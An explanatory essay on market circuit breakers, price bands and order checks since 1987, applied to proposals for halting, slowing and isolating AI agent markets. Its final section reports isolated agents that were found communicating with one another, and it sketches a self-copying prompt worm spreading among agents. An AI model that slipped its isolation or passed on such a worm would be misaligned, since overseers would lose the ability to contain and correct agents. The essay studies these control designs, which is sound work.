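# Circuit breakers and firebreaks from market regulation, applied to AI agents

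## Market-wide trading halts since the 1987 crash

In financial regulation, a circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts or slows activity when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold. The quantity and threshold together are its trigger. US stock exchanges adopted such rules after the crash of October 1987. Researchers and central banks now propose similar ones for large numbers of interacting AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions towards a goal with little human supervision. In both settings the danger is a cascade, a failure in which each participant's reaction sets off further harmful reactions in others. A firebreak is a barrier that guards against the same danger by keeping a failure in one part of a system from reaching other parts, even if no one has noticed the failure. "Circuit breaker" can also mean a method for training AI models to cut off harmful output,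 or a software pattern for cutting off calls to an overloaded service, which is the subject of Brooker's *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (2022).

Markets have the longest record of using halts, but it contains few cases. The US market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on only five days between 1988 and the end of 2020.

### How selling fed on itself in 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), whose report is usually called the Brady Report after its chairman, Nicholas Brady, traced the first declines of the previous week to a bad trade figure and a tax proposal that hurt takeover stocks. It focused mainly on why the decline became a rout.

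Portfolio insurance explains much of the 1987 crash. Pension funds and other institutions used this strategy to try to cap their losses by selling as prices fell. A formula set how much to sell, and the fund sold at whatever price it could get. Portfolio insurers liked to sell stock index futures (contracts whose value follows an index such as the S&P 500) because they wrongly believed the futures market could take huge orders with little effect on the price. Their selling pushed futures below the value of the underlying shares, and arbitrageurs, who profit from such gaps, bought the cheap futures and sold the shares. This spread the fall to the stock market, where lower prices triggered more selling under the formulas. Other traders could predict these sales and sold ahead of them.

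The task force estimated that the formulas called for selling $20 to $30 billion of stock within a few days. On the Monday, the insurers sold about $4 billion of futures, over 40% of futures volume excluding market makers' own trades, and they still had most of their selling left to do.

From about 2 p.m., delays in DOT, the automated order system of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), drove away many of the arbitrageurs who sent their share orders through it. They had been selling shares and buying futures, and without their buying, futures sank to a discount of 20 index points. The task force said this discount acted as a "billboard" for further falls. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter.

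Tuesday came closer to testing a deliberate halt. Futures fell 27% between 10:00 a.m. and 12:15 p.m., when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading in them. With most of the portfolio insurers shut out and no futures discount on display to signal further falls, the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. The futures market reopened just after 1 p.m., the insurers resumed selling, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The suspension had interrupted the loop without removing any part of it. The task force credited the eventual recovery to a run of large companies announcing that they would buy back their own shares.

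The task force recommended circuit breakers along with a single agency for problems that cross markets, unified clearing of trades, consistent rules on borrowing, and better information on who was trading what. It argued that a pause gives firms time to settle up and check that everyone is solvent, and gives buyers who do not trade by formula time to study the figures before they commit. The task force also argued, though this is less often repeated, that a known halt affects behaviour before any crisis. Funds find it harder to believe that they can sell any amount at any moment, which discourages strategies that depend on doing so.

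The report conceded that trading halts lock investors in and interfere with hedging, but argued that planned halts would be better than the unplanned ones of October 1987, which it called "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". It also said that halts had to cover stocks, futures and options together, because the loss of one link between these markets had done damage on Monday, October 19.

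### The rule and its thresholds

The exchanges introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in October 1988 with the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. The current version dates from April 2013, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. It depends only on how the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, compares with its close on the previous trading day. Each day, the markets convert three percentage thresholds into index levels.

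A fall of 7% (Level 1) or 13% (Level 2) between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. stops all US stock trading for 15 minutes. Under the SEC's terms, each of these halts can happen only once a day, so if the market recovers and then drops 7% again, trading continues unless the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall (Level 3) ends trading for the day at any time of the trading day. NYSE's *MWCB FAQ* describes the 15 minutes as a minimum. Trading then restarts with an auction, in which the exchange gathers buy and sell orders for a stock and matches them at a single price. The SEC's page for investors, *Stock market circuit breakers*, still listed these thresholds in June 2026.

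| In force from | Fall that trips the breaker | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | Dow down 250 or 400 points (then about 12% and 19%) | 1 hour; 2 hours |
| July 1996 | Same points (by then about 4.5% and 7%) | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| 1997 | Dow down 350 or 550 points | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| April 1998 | Dow down 10%, 20% or 30% | 1 hour; 2 hours; rest of day (different late in the day) |
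| April 2013 | S&P 500 down 7%, 13% or 20% | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; rest of day |

Today's breaker trips at a smaller percentage fall than the original did in 1988, and its first-level halt is a quarter as long. The 1988 rule set its thresholds in points, so it became tighter as the market rose. A drop of 250 points was a 12% fall in 1988 and a 4.5% fall by 1996. The SEC pressed the exchanges to raise the thresholds, but they did so only part of the way. Percentages replaced points after the breaker tripped on a day when hardly anyone thought it should have. The cut to 7% followed the flash crash of 2010, which had not reached the 10% threshold.

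### October 1997

That day was 27 October 1997, in a sell-off prompted by financial turmoil in Asia. According to the staff reconstruction in the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54%, at 2:36 p.m. The market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading stopped for half an hour. Most firms told the staff that they just waited for trading to resume, since they had no cash problems to fix and few backlogs to check. Trading resumed at 3:06, and within 24 minutes the Dow had reached the 550-point threshold, which closed the market half an hour early. The next day the Dow rose 4.7%.

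Virtually every firm interviewed said that the second threshold had pulled prices towards it. This is the magnet effect, in which an approaching halt speeds up the trading that triggers it. The SEC staff's figures are partly consistent with this. S&P 500 stocks fell by 0.01% a minute through the morning, by 0.03% a minute shortly before the first halt, and by 0.10% a minute in the 24 minutes between the reopening and the second halt. The effective gap between buying and selling prices on the NYSE widened from 10.6 cents a share in the morning to 18.1 cents in those 24 minutes. But the fall did not accelerate steadily as prices neared the threshold, and the staff would not attribute its speed to the circuit breaker alone based on one afternoon.

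The case is even weaker for the first threshold. At 1:59 p.m. the Dow came within seven points of that threshold, then rebounded by about 70 points. Volume did not jump before the halt.

In the interviews, firms running quantitative trading programs said that the approaching halts did not affect their selling, because their models did not account for halts and the firms could not add them in an afternoon. A magnet effect requires participants who can identify the threshold and act on it. Unlike those programs, an AI agent that can read the rulebook might do both.

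### Why an approaching halt might speed up selling

Avanidhar Subrahmanyam made a theoretical argument in 1994 that a circuit breaker can make prices move further as the market nears a halt. Without a breaker, a fund that has to sell some shares today at any price can spread the sale over the day. If the index is down 6% and trading halts at 7%, the fund risks being unable to sell if it waits, so it sells now. Other funds do the same while there are few buyers, and the price moves further than it would have if they had all spread out their sales.

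Subrahmanyam assumes that these investors need to trade. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) instead derive the wish to trade, and find a magnet effect without any panic or forced seller. An earlier draft, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), describes how the model works. Two kinds of investor, A and B, trade one stock for one day, and the stock pays a dividend at the end of the day. Both can see the dividend's expected value change, but they disagree about its growth rate. A's estimate is correct, and in the simplest case B's is too low by a fixed amount. Both maximise the expected logarithm of their final wealth, so neither will accept any chance of ending with nothing. The stock market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls to (1 − α) times its opening level.

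With no breaker, the price S is an average of the two investors' own valuations, weighted by their shares of total wealth:

1/S = w_A/S_A + w_B/S_B

If B has a tenth of the wealth, B's pessimism has little effect. A, the optimist, borrows from B and holds more stock than A's own wealth would buy.

A closure changes who sets the price. An investor who cannot sell until the end of the day cannot safely hold stock with borrowed money, because a further fall could wipe out their wealth. At the moment of the halt, A must therefore give up all borrowing, and the price must drop to B's valuation before B is willing to put all of B's wealth into the stock. So the price at the halt is the lower of S_A and S_B, however small B's share of the wealth. A anticipates this and starts selling early, which lowers the price before the threshold is reached.

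In the draft's main example, the threshold is a 5% fall, the dividend's volatility is 3% a day, and B holds 10% of the wealth and underestimates growth by two percentage points a day. A quarter of the way through the day, the stock's volatility climbs to 6% at the threshold, compared with a peak of about 3.2% without a breaker. The breaker also raises the chance of reaching the threshold within a given time. This increase is negligible when the price is far from the threshold, grows as the price approaches it, and vanishes right at the edge, where a breach is nearly certain with or without a breaker. A regulator who picks a threshold from the price history of a market with no breaker will therefore underestimate how often the breaker will trip.

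However, a breaker in the model also makes very large daily price swings rarer, even as it makes middling ones more common. The fall in price also depends on safe bonds being scarce in the economy. If there are enough bonds and the optimist is rich enough, A can own the whole market without borrowing, and the breaker can then raise the price and make it less volatile. In the published paper, the overall effect on investors' welfare can be positive or negative, depending on whether they trade mostly to share risk or to speculate on mistaken beliefs.

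A larger limit is that the basic model leaves out late payments, rumours about clearing houses and investors who don't know what others are doing, which were the Brady report's reasons for wanting a pause. The 2017 draft says such frictions have to be added before anyone can measure the benefits of a halt. The model shows the harm from halting a market that was working, so it doesn't establish that halts do harm in a crash.

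Chen and his co-authors used transactions in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold. Vereckey reports that volatility, trading volume and the likelihood of sharp falls all rose as that distance shrank, and that volatility rose faster near the threshold. The model predicts this pattern, but one would expect roughly the same on any day bad enough to bring the index near a 7% loss, so it is weaker evidence for the model than it first looks.

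Laboratory markets avoid that problem but are less realistic. *An experimental study of circuit breakers* compared nine of them under three rules: a closure, a temporary halt, or no interruption. Participants facing a closure traded earlier, as Subrahmanyam had argued, but prices strayed no further from the asset's true value than in the markets without a breaker. The claim that traders hurry is therefore separate from the claim that their hurrying distorts the price, though the two are often combined.

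### China in 2016 and the US in March 2020

China had the worst experience on record. After a steep fall in 2015, its regulators introduced a breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5%, and closed the market for the day if it moved 7%. On 4 January 2016, the first trading day under the rule, the index hit the 5% threshold, then hit the 7% threshold seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit both again, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes. The authorities suspended the rule that day.

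Wang, Kim and colleagues conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed price adjustment. Chen argues that the 5% threshold was too tight for a market as volatile as China's, where ordinary bad news can move prices that far. The gap between thresholds probably mattered too. Once trading resumed, a further fall of two percentage points would halt it until the next day, so holders with any doubts had good reason to sell at once. The American thresholds in October 1997 were similar, at about 4.5% and 7.1%, and there too the second halt quickly followed the first. These are only two cases, nearly two decades apart, but I expect the gap between thresholds to matter at least as much as the level of the first one.

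The US breaker went unused for more than 22 years. Then it tripped four times in ten days as Covid-19 spread, on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, each time at Level 1, a 7% fall. The index did not reach the 13% threshold on any of those days. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no market-wide halt since. Overnight futures trading has a separate 7% limit, and NBC Miami reported that futures on the Russell 2000 index of smaller companies briefly reached it in 2025.

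Researchers interpret the March 2020 halts differently. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy looked at prices just before the halts and thought the falls were large and seemed to accelerate towards the threshold, as a magnet effect would imply. Chen found "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index neared the threshold, and suspects the market would have managed without the halts. The World Federation of Exchanges, in a study reported in Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (2022), found that returns on average stabilised around the halts. The federation represents the exchanges that operate these rules, so its findings need some care, but that is no reason to dismiss trade-by-trade data. The harder problem is that there is no March 2020 without halts for comparison, and four halts in one crisis are close to a single observation.

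Defenders of halts also have a theoretical case. Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein argued in 1991 that when traders lack information about one another's orders, a halt can give them that information and improve the trades that follow. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare a falling stock market to a bank run, in which people sell because they expect others to sell. A pause may help if it lets them find out that others are not selling. In 1987, however, they would have learned that portfolio insurers still had billions of dollars left to sell.

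*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (Mizuta and Yagi, 2023) simulates a case where halting trading clearly works. A thousand simulated traders deal in a stock worth 10,000, and for a while a share of their orders turn into mistaken sales. The price falls by about 2,050 with no rule in place, but by only 315 with a breaker that trips when the price moves 100 within a set period. The breaker helps because the errors and the stop-loss selling they provoke run out while trading is halted. The paper limits this finding to erroneous orders in single stocks. Its simulated traders also follow rules that take no account of the breaker, so no magnet effect could arise.

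Halts may not improve prices once trading resumes. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, studied short automatic halts in S&P 500 futures immediately after economic announcements and found that prices mostly overshot the change the news warranted. These halts are much shorter than a Level 1 halt, and they follow real news, when a pause helps least.

Several critics would keep circuit breakers but change the trigger. Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019), in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, find that a halt triggered at a set price pulls the market toward that price, and that a halt triggered at a set level of volatility increases volatility less. Chen wants regulators to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading. A fall in the index does not provide that evidence, because the present rule treats a 7% fall on news of a pandemic the same as a 7% fall caused by formula-driven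 sales that set off more such sales.

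## Price bands, order checks and delays since the 2010 flash crash

Chen's proposal to trigger halts on direct evidence of disorderly trading had a precedent at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. On 6 May 2010 the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds in the E-mini, a heavily traded S&P 500 futures contract, because a chain of automatic sales was about to start. Prices stopped falling and soon recovered. After this "flash crash", US regulators put price limits on individual stocks and required brokers to check orders before sending them to an exchange.

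### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Worries about Greek debt had already pulled the market down when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the official account, a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The fund used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. According to the joint report, an earlier sale of the same size, done partly by hand, had taken the fund more than five hours.

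Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very quickly and rarely hold much for long. Arbitrageurs also bought futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market, as in 1987. The high-frequency traders soon resold, largely to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This reselling raised trading volume, which the fund's program used to set its pace, so the program sold faster even though there were no more buyers willing to keep the contracts than before.

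Kirilenko and his co-authors had records of every E-mini trade, by account, for that day and the three days before. The short-term traders' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. They also compared changes in holdings with changes in price, second by second. This relationship was the same during the crash as on the earlier days for high-frequency traders, but it changed for slower market makers. A monitor using this measure would therefore have detected nothing unusual in the high-frequency traders' behaviour.

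The fund's order may not have been the only cause of the crash. US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty to such "spoofing" in 2016.

By 2:45:28, waiting buy orders for the E-mini totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's "stop logic" then paused trading. It does so when the next batch of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a given level, would move the price more than six index points. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but none could execute. An auction then set the price at which trading resumed.

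The fund had sold only about 35,000 contracts by then and kept selling as prices rose, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), so the recovery didn't depend on the fund stopping. In 1987, a suspension lasting most of an hour had only delayed the insurers' selling. The length of a pause therefore seems to matter less than whether buyers are ready to come in. The 2010 pause didn't return the market to normal, either. CFTC staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices soon closed but that far fewer orders were waiting than before, the trade body FIA reported.

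### Why the halt did not reach the stock market

The futures pause did not cover stocks, and the market-wide circuit breaker never tripped. In *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, her Senate testimony as SEC chairman, Schapiro (2010) put the Dow's low at 9.16% below the previous close, short of the 10% threshold. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because after 2:30 p.m. the rule then in force required a 20% fall.

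A lower threshold would have been of limited help. The Dow was down 3.9% at 2:42 and reached its low at 2:47, then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. A 15-minute halt triggered at 7% would have begun near the bottom and lasted longer than the rest of the fall and most of the rebound.

Some stocks fell much further than the index. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many market makers had withdrawn, leaving only "stub quotes", token offers to buy at prices such as one cent. Orders to sell at the best available price executed against these quotes. One stock opened above $40, traded at a penny, and closed above $40.

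The NYSE had its own brake, which switched a stock from automatic to manual trading when its price moved by roughly 1% to 3% within 30 seconds. Other exchanges kept trading and could ignore NYSE prices during the slowdown. Some market participants told CFTC and SEC staff that the slowdown sent sell orders to venues with fewer buyers, while others thought it gave the NYSE time to find buyers. The staff's preliminary report left the question open, but the first view suggests that a brake is weaker when participants can avoid it by going elsewhere.

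### How limit-up/limit-down works

The exchanges first responded, in June 2010, by pausing trading in a stock everywhere for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The rule acted only after a trade had taken place, so a mistaken trade could set it off. The first pause came on 16 June, after erroneous trades in Washington Post Company stock at about twice the market price.

In April 2011 the exchanges proposed a replacement, which the SEC describes as a market-wide "limit up-limit down" mechanism. It took effect in stages from April 2013. It bars a stock from trading outside a price band, which is a range around its recent average price. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) gives the current rules.

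The starting point is the reference price, which is the average price of eligible trades over the previous five minutes. A central data processor calculates this average continuously but changes the official reference price only when the average has moved by at least 1%, and keeps each one for at least 30 seconds. The band follows from a simple formula:

band limits = reference price × (1 ± percentage)

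| Previous day's closing price | S&P 500 and Russell 1000 stocks, and heavily traded funds | Other stocks and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

The percentages double in the last 25 minutes of the day for the first group and for other stocks priced at $3 or less. Funds that use borrowing or derivatives to multiply an index's daily moves have proportionally wider bands.

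If a large company's stock has a reference price of $40, a 5% band allows it to trade from $38 to $42. No exchange may complete a trade below $38, so an order to sell at any price can't execute at one cent, as some did in 2010.

Suppose sellers offer shares at $38 and buyers don't take them all. The stock enters a limit state, and the processor stops updating the band. Trading can continue inside the band for 15 seconds. If buyers then take the remaining shares, or the sellers cancel their orders, the limit state ends and the processor calculates a new band from the latest five-minute average. If that average is $39.20, the new band runs from $37.24 to $41.16.

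If the offers at $38 are still there after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute trading pause on every venue. Investors can still enter orders during the pause, and the exchange then tries to reopen the stock with an auction. It can extend the pause by five minutes, according to the limit-up/limit-down (LULD) Plan website. In the last ten minutes of the day, a paused stock goes straight to the closing auction.

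Because the band moves with the price, a stock that falls gradually can lose far more than 5% in a day without triggering a pause. The band therefore works partly as a speed limit, a rule that delays actions or caps their rate without stopping them. The 15-second wait gives a brief shortage of buyers time to pass, and the pause is for cases where the price may need to move further.

### How often stocks pause, and with what effect

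Limit-up/limit-down is triggered thousands of times a year, unlike the market-wide breaker. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses per trading day. Pauses amounted to 11.1% of limit states, so most limit states ended without one. About 65% of the pauses were in stocks outside the large-company group and priced at $3 or more.

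These counts do not show what would have happened without the bands, and the committee represents the exchanges and the industry regulator that run the bands. Evidence from the plan's trial period is mixed. The SEC made the plan permanent in 2019 after finding that it dealt effectively with extreme volatility. But data in an SEC staff paper suggested no reduction in "clearly erroneous" trades, which are so far from the market price that exchanges may cancel them.

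The worst day for the mechanism was 24 August 2015, when US stocks opened sharply lower after Chinese shares plunged. The SEC counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 stocks and funds, about 30 times the daily average for 2025. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of securities and trade like stocks. Market makers usually keep a fund's share price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other.

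That morning, many of the stocks the funds held were paused or had not yet opened. Market makers could not tell what the funds were worth or hedge their purchases, so some offered very low prices and others stopped quoting. Vanguard's consumer staples fund fell about 32% at one point, while its holdings were down about 9%. The funds then hit their own bands and paused, which made prices even harder to work out. When a fund reopened too low, the low price became its new reference price, so a recovery could hit the upper band and pause the fund again.

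Each pause followed the rules for one security, but together the pauses spread disruption, because traders relied on the price of one security to trade another. The exchanges later changed their reopening auctions, partly to keep a stock from resuming trading while buy and sell orders were badly out of balance. Even so, halting one part of a linked system can deprive other parts of inputs they need.

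In *How effective are trading pauses?* (2019), Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath used Nasdaq order records to study ordinary pauses under the rules introduced after May 2010. To separate the effect of a pause from that of the price move that caused it, they used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period. Pauses tended to break short-term price trends and helped prices absorb information. But volatility rose afterwards and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, so the study found no "cooling off". Traders also behaved differently before a pause because they knew the rule existed, which is a condition for the magnet effect.

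This is better evidence than a single dramatic day. It also suggests that regulators should judge a pause by whether it interrupts a run of sales and leads to a more accurate price, since a pause apparently can't be relied on to make later trading calmer.

The newest price bands don't pause trading automatically. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) covers overnight trading from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., with an expected start on 6 December 2026. For most stocks, the lower limit is 20% below the lower of two prices from the previous afternoon and evening, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher one. Both limits stay fixed all night. The listing exchange can halt a stock if the band is interfering with trading, but the stock then stays closed until the overnight session ends. Leaving out automatic pauses makes sense if a pause is meant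 to bring in buyers, since few are likely to appear within five minutes in the middle of the night.

### Checks before an order reaches the market

Bands and pauses respond to prices, so they can fail to stop a firm that is sending huge numbers of unintended orders at ordinary prices. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, addresses this by requiring brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. Previously, some brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's identity without the broker checking them first. Schapiro had told the Senate that the SEC wanted to end this "unfiltered" access.

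The rule requires any broker with direct access to an exchange to run automatic checks on each order before sending it. The checks must block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

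Knight Capital, one of the largest US stock trading firms, failed to do this on 1 August 2012, according to an October 2013 SEC order against it. Before trading opened that day, a technician installed new software on seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which the eighth server still had. The code that counted completed trades no longer worked with that function, so the server kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled.

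In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and no one acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old function too.

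Knight had position limits, but its systems did not automatically block orders that breached them. One monitoring tool depended on a person watching a screen. Knight also had no adequate check comparing orders leaving the router with orders entering it. Such a check would have revealed the fault within moments. The firm paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule.

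A limit on Knight's own orders would have worked much better than a price-based trigger. The SEC linked Knight's trading to price moves of more than 5% in 75 of the 154 stocks, and price moves were a weaker warning sign in the rest. An order limit would have worked in all 154, without anyone having to decide whether the market was disorderly.

But the same check would have done little about the flash crash. The mutual fund group intended its sale and could afford it, and the high-frequency traders were keeping their positions small, so each order could have passed a check for insufficient capital and obvious errors. To slow the sale, a broker would have needed to limit how fast a customer could sell relative to the number of willing buyers, and the fund's program had already produced a wrong estimate of that number by relying on trading volume.

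### Delays and batch auctions

The Investors Exchange (IEX), which became a US stock exchange in 2016, delays incoming orders even on calm days. It sends them through about 38 miles of coiled cable, which adds 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). The delay is meant to protect orders whose prices follow the best prices on other exchanges.

Suppose one of these orders is a bid to buy at $10.00, and prices elsewhere drop to $9.99. Without a delay, a very fast trader might see the change first and sell to the buyer at the outdated price of $10.00. On IEX, the cable delays the fast trader's order but not the exchange's update to the bid, so the bid is at $9.99 by the time the sell order arrives.

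Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a larger change in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). On most exchanges, the first order to arrive wins, so when news changes a stock's value, traders race to hit outdated quotes before the firms that posted them can cancel. The paper calls this "sniping". In its basic model, the gap s between buying and selling prices satisfies

λᵢ × s/2 = λⱼ × L(s)

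Here λᵢ is the rate at which ordinary investors arrive to trade, λⱼ is the rate at which news arrives, and L(s) is the average gain from sniping an outdated quote, counted as zero when the price moves too little to make sniping worthwhile. The left side is what a market maker earns from investors. The right side is the total gain from sniping, which ordinary investors fund through the gap. The number of fast traders does not appear in the equation, so adding more of them does not narrow the gap.

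The paper also compares S&P 500 futures with a fund that tracks the same index. As traders became faster between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of a profitable difference between the two prices fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit per opportunity stayed about the same. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, in the three days before the flash crash, prices rose in the second after high-frequency traders were net buyers, which is consistent with sniping.

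The proposed remedy is to hold frequent batch auctions, perhaps every tenth of a second. The exchange would treat all orders that arrived during each interval as simultaneous and match them in one auction. Being a thousandth of a second faster would then matter only if news came in the last thousandth of a second before an auction, about 1% of the time. Traders trying to trade against the same outdated quote would also have to compete on price, so the gain would go mostly to the firm that posted the quote.

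Both designs mainly address the advantage of being slightly faster than others, rather than cascades. The futures pause in 2010 lasted about 14,000 times as long as IEX's delay. Budish and his co-authors suggest that batch auctions could also make markets more stable, because computers would have time to process the latest prices before acting. That might help with errors caused by outdated data, but the selling in the flash crash did not depend on a lead of a few milliseconds. The steepest part of the fall lasted about four and a half minutes, long enough for some 2,700 batch auctions, and the fund's program could have kept selling in every one.

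## Proposals to halt, slow or separate AI agents

A stock exchange can halt trading because every order passes through its computers and has a price. AI agents buy goods, write code, query databases and instruct one another through many unrelated services, so a rule for halting them needs different triggers and someone able to enforce it.

The most detailed proposal is *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind. It argues that human-level general ability might first appear in a network of narrower agents that pass tasks to one another, where tests of single agents could miss it. It therefore proposes rules for the markets in which agents deal with one another, but says that many of the measures still need development.

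### A breaker with several stages

The paper's circuit breaker would monitor a whole market of agents for sudden changes. The suggested triggers include a rapid rise in how often agents transact with one another, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources, and a high rate of new tools appearing in the network. The paper gives no numerical thresholds.

The mildest response raises transaction costs or limits request rates for particular fast-moving agents, or for one part of the market. The most severe pauses all "non-essential agentic activity" across the system. To guard against sudden gains in ability, the system would also quarantine agents and cap their resources if they begin creating new agents quickly or their success rate on benchmark tasks jumps. In an emergency, it could also disable whole classes of tools, such as those that let agents modify themselves.

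The restart condition is the biggest departure from stock-market practice. A Level 1 halt in US stocks ends after about 15 minutes, whether or not anyone knows why prices fell. In the DeepMind design, a halt automatically sends the anomaly for analysis, and full activity resumes only after someone has classified it and, if necessary, contained it. A condition like this might have kept the futures market closed on 20 October 1987, when it reopened with portfolio insurers still waiting to sell. But companies wouldn't know whether a halt would last ten minutes or two days, which gives them a good reason to move their agents to a market without the rule. The people analysing the anomaly will also be under pressure to call it harmless.

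Tomašev and his co-authors also suggest small taxes on interactions between agents. An extra message costs an agent almost nothing, so agents can flood one another with offers or query a service continuously. They base the idea on the "Tobin tax", a small charge on financial transactions meant to discourage very rapid trading. In one example, agents pay to add text to a shared database. The fee is high if the text is 95% redundant with existing entries and low if it adds new, verifiable information.

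Such a tax slows only agents that take account of costs. Knight Capital's faulty software lost about $10 million a minute without slowing down, so a small fee on each order would have made little difference.

The proposed firebreak would insulate agent markets from the open internet, live financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through vetted gateways, and people would check the agents' code, payments and outgoing messages before these took effect. Firewalls would also divide the market internally. For example, an agent that runs code could call an agent that reads databases only through a slow, monitored gateway.

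Full insulation would give the best protection, but an agent market is valuable because it can affect the outside world. Tomašev and colleagues therefore prefer a partly open market in which operators define and monitor every connection. They also warn that agents could produce more output than people can check. Even partial separation is unlikely to arise by itself. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, predicts that the current path will lead to a vast and "highly permeable" agent economy. Barriers can also fail. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another.

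### Delays and separate channels

Agents can also destabilise a market even when none is faulty. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes a market such as home energy in which many households use shopping agents. When one supplier cuts its price slightly, a large share of the agents switch to it at once. The supplier responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next cheapest supplier, which then raises its own.

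The report suggests two controls. A mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction would give suppliers, regulators and other agents time to respond. Monitors would track how many agents were switching together and trigger rate limits or pauses if the pattern looked unstable.

However, a delay could make this loop worse. If a switch takes effect a day after the agent chooses it, and the agent cannot withdraw, many more households can commit to the cheap supplier before its price changes. A delay is more likely to help if agents can see the queue growing and cancel, as traders could during the five-second futures pause in 2010.

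Reid and colleagues also propose circuit breakers for resources that agents share, such as a pool of prepaid access to an online service. When total use passes a threshold, the platform would slow the agents and, if necessary, pause them. Reid and colleagues cite simulations in which language models with neutral instructions usually exhausted a renewable resource quickly, even though a sustainable strategy was available.

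Another firebreak would be agent channels, which carry agents' traffic separately from people's. A channel could be a special software interface, a block of internet addresses or a separate routing system. Guest Wi-Fi networks restrict unfamiliar devices in a similar way. If a worm (here, a malicious prompt that gets each agent to copy it to others) began spreading through a payment service, the company could close its agent channel and leave human customers connected. But a channel mainly separates agents from people, so the worm could still spread among the agents inside it until someone closed or divided the channel.

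Agents would also have to use the channel. Services could attract them with faster responses and higher rate limits than on pages built for people, but this incentive may weaken as agents get better at using ordinary websites. Reid and colleagues note that agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework released in January 2026, already check in to flights and manage personal accounts on the open web. Agents can also write ordinary programs that contact a service for them, and the service's operator may be unable to tell this traffic from that of other software.

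### The Bank of England and simulated markets

In *Agents of change*, a speech in June, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability said that simulations could explore "whether guardrails are needed, analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" (Breeden, 2026). These would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden did not announce any guardrails. She was concerned that agents responding alike to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility when markets were already under stress. She also raised the possibility of building public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

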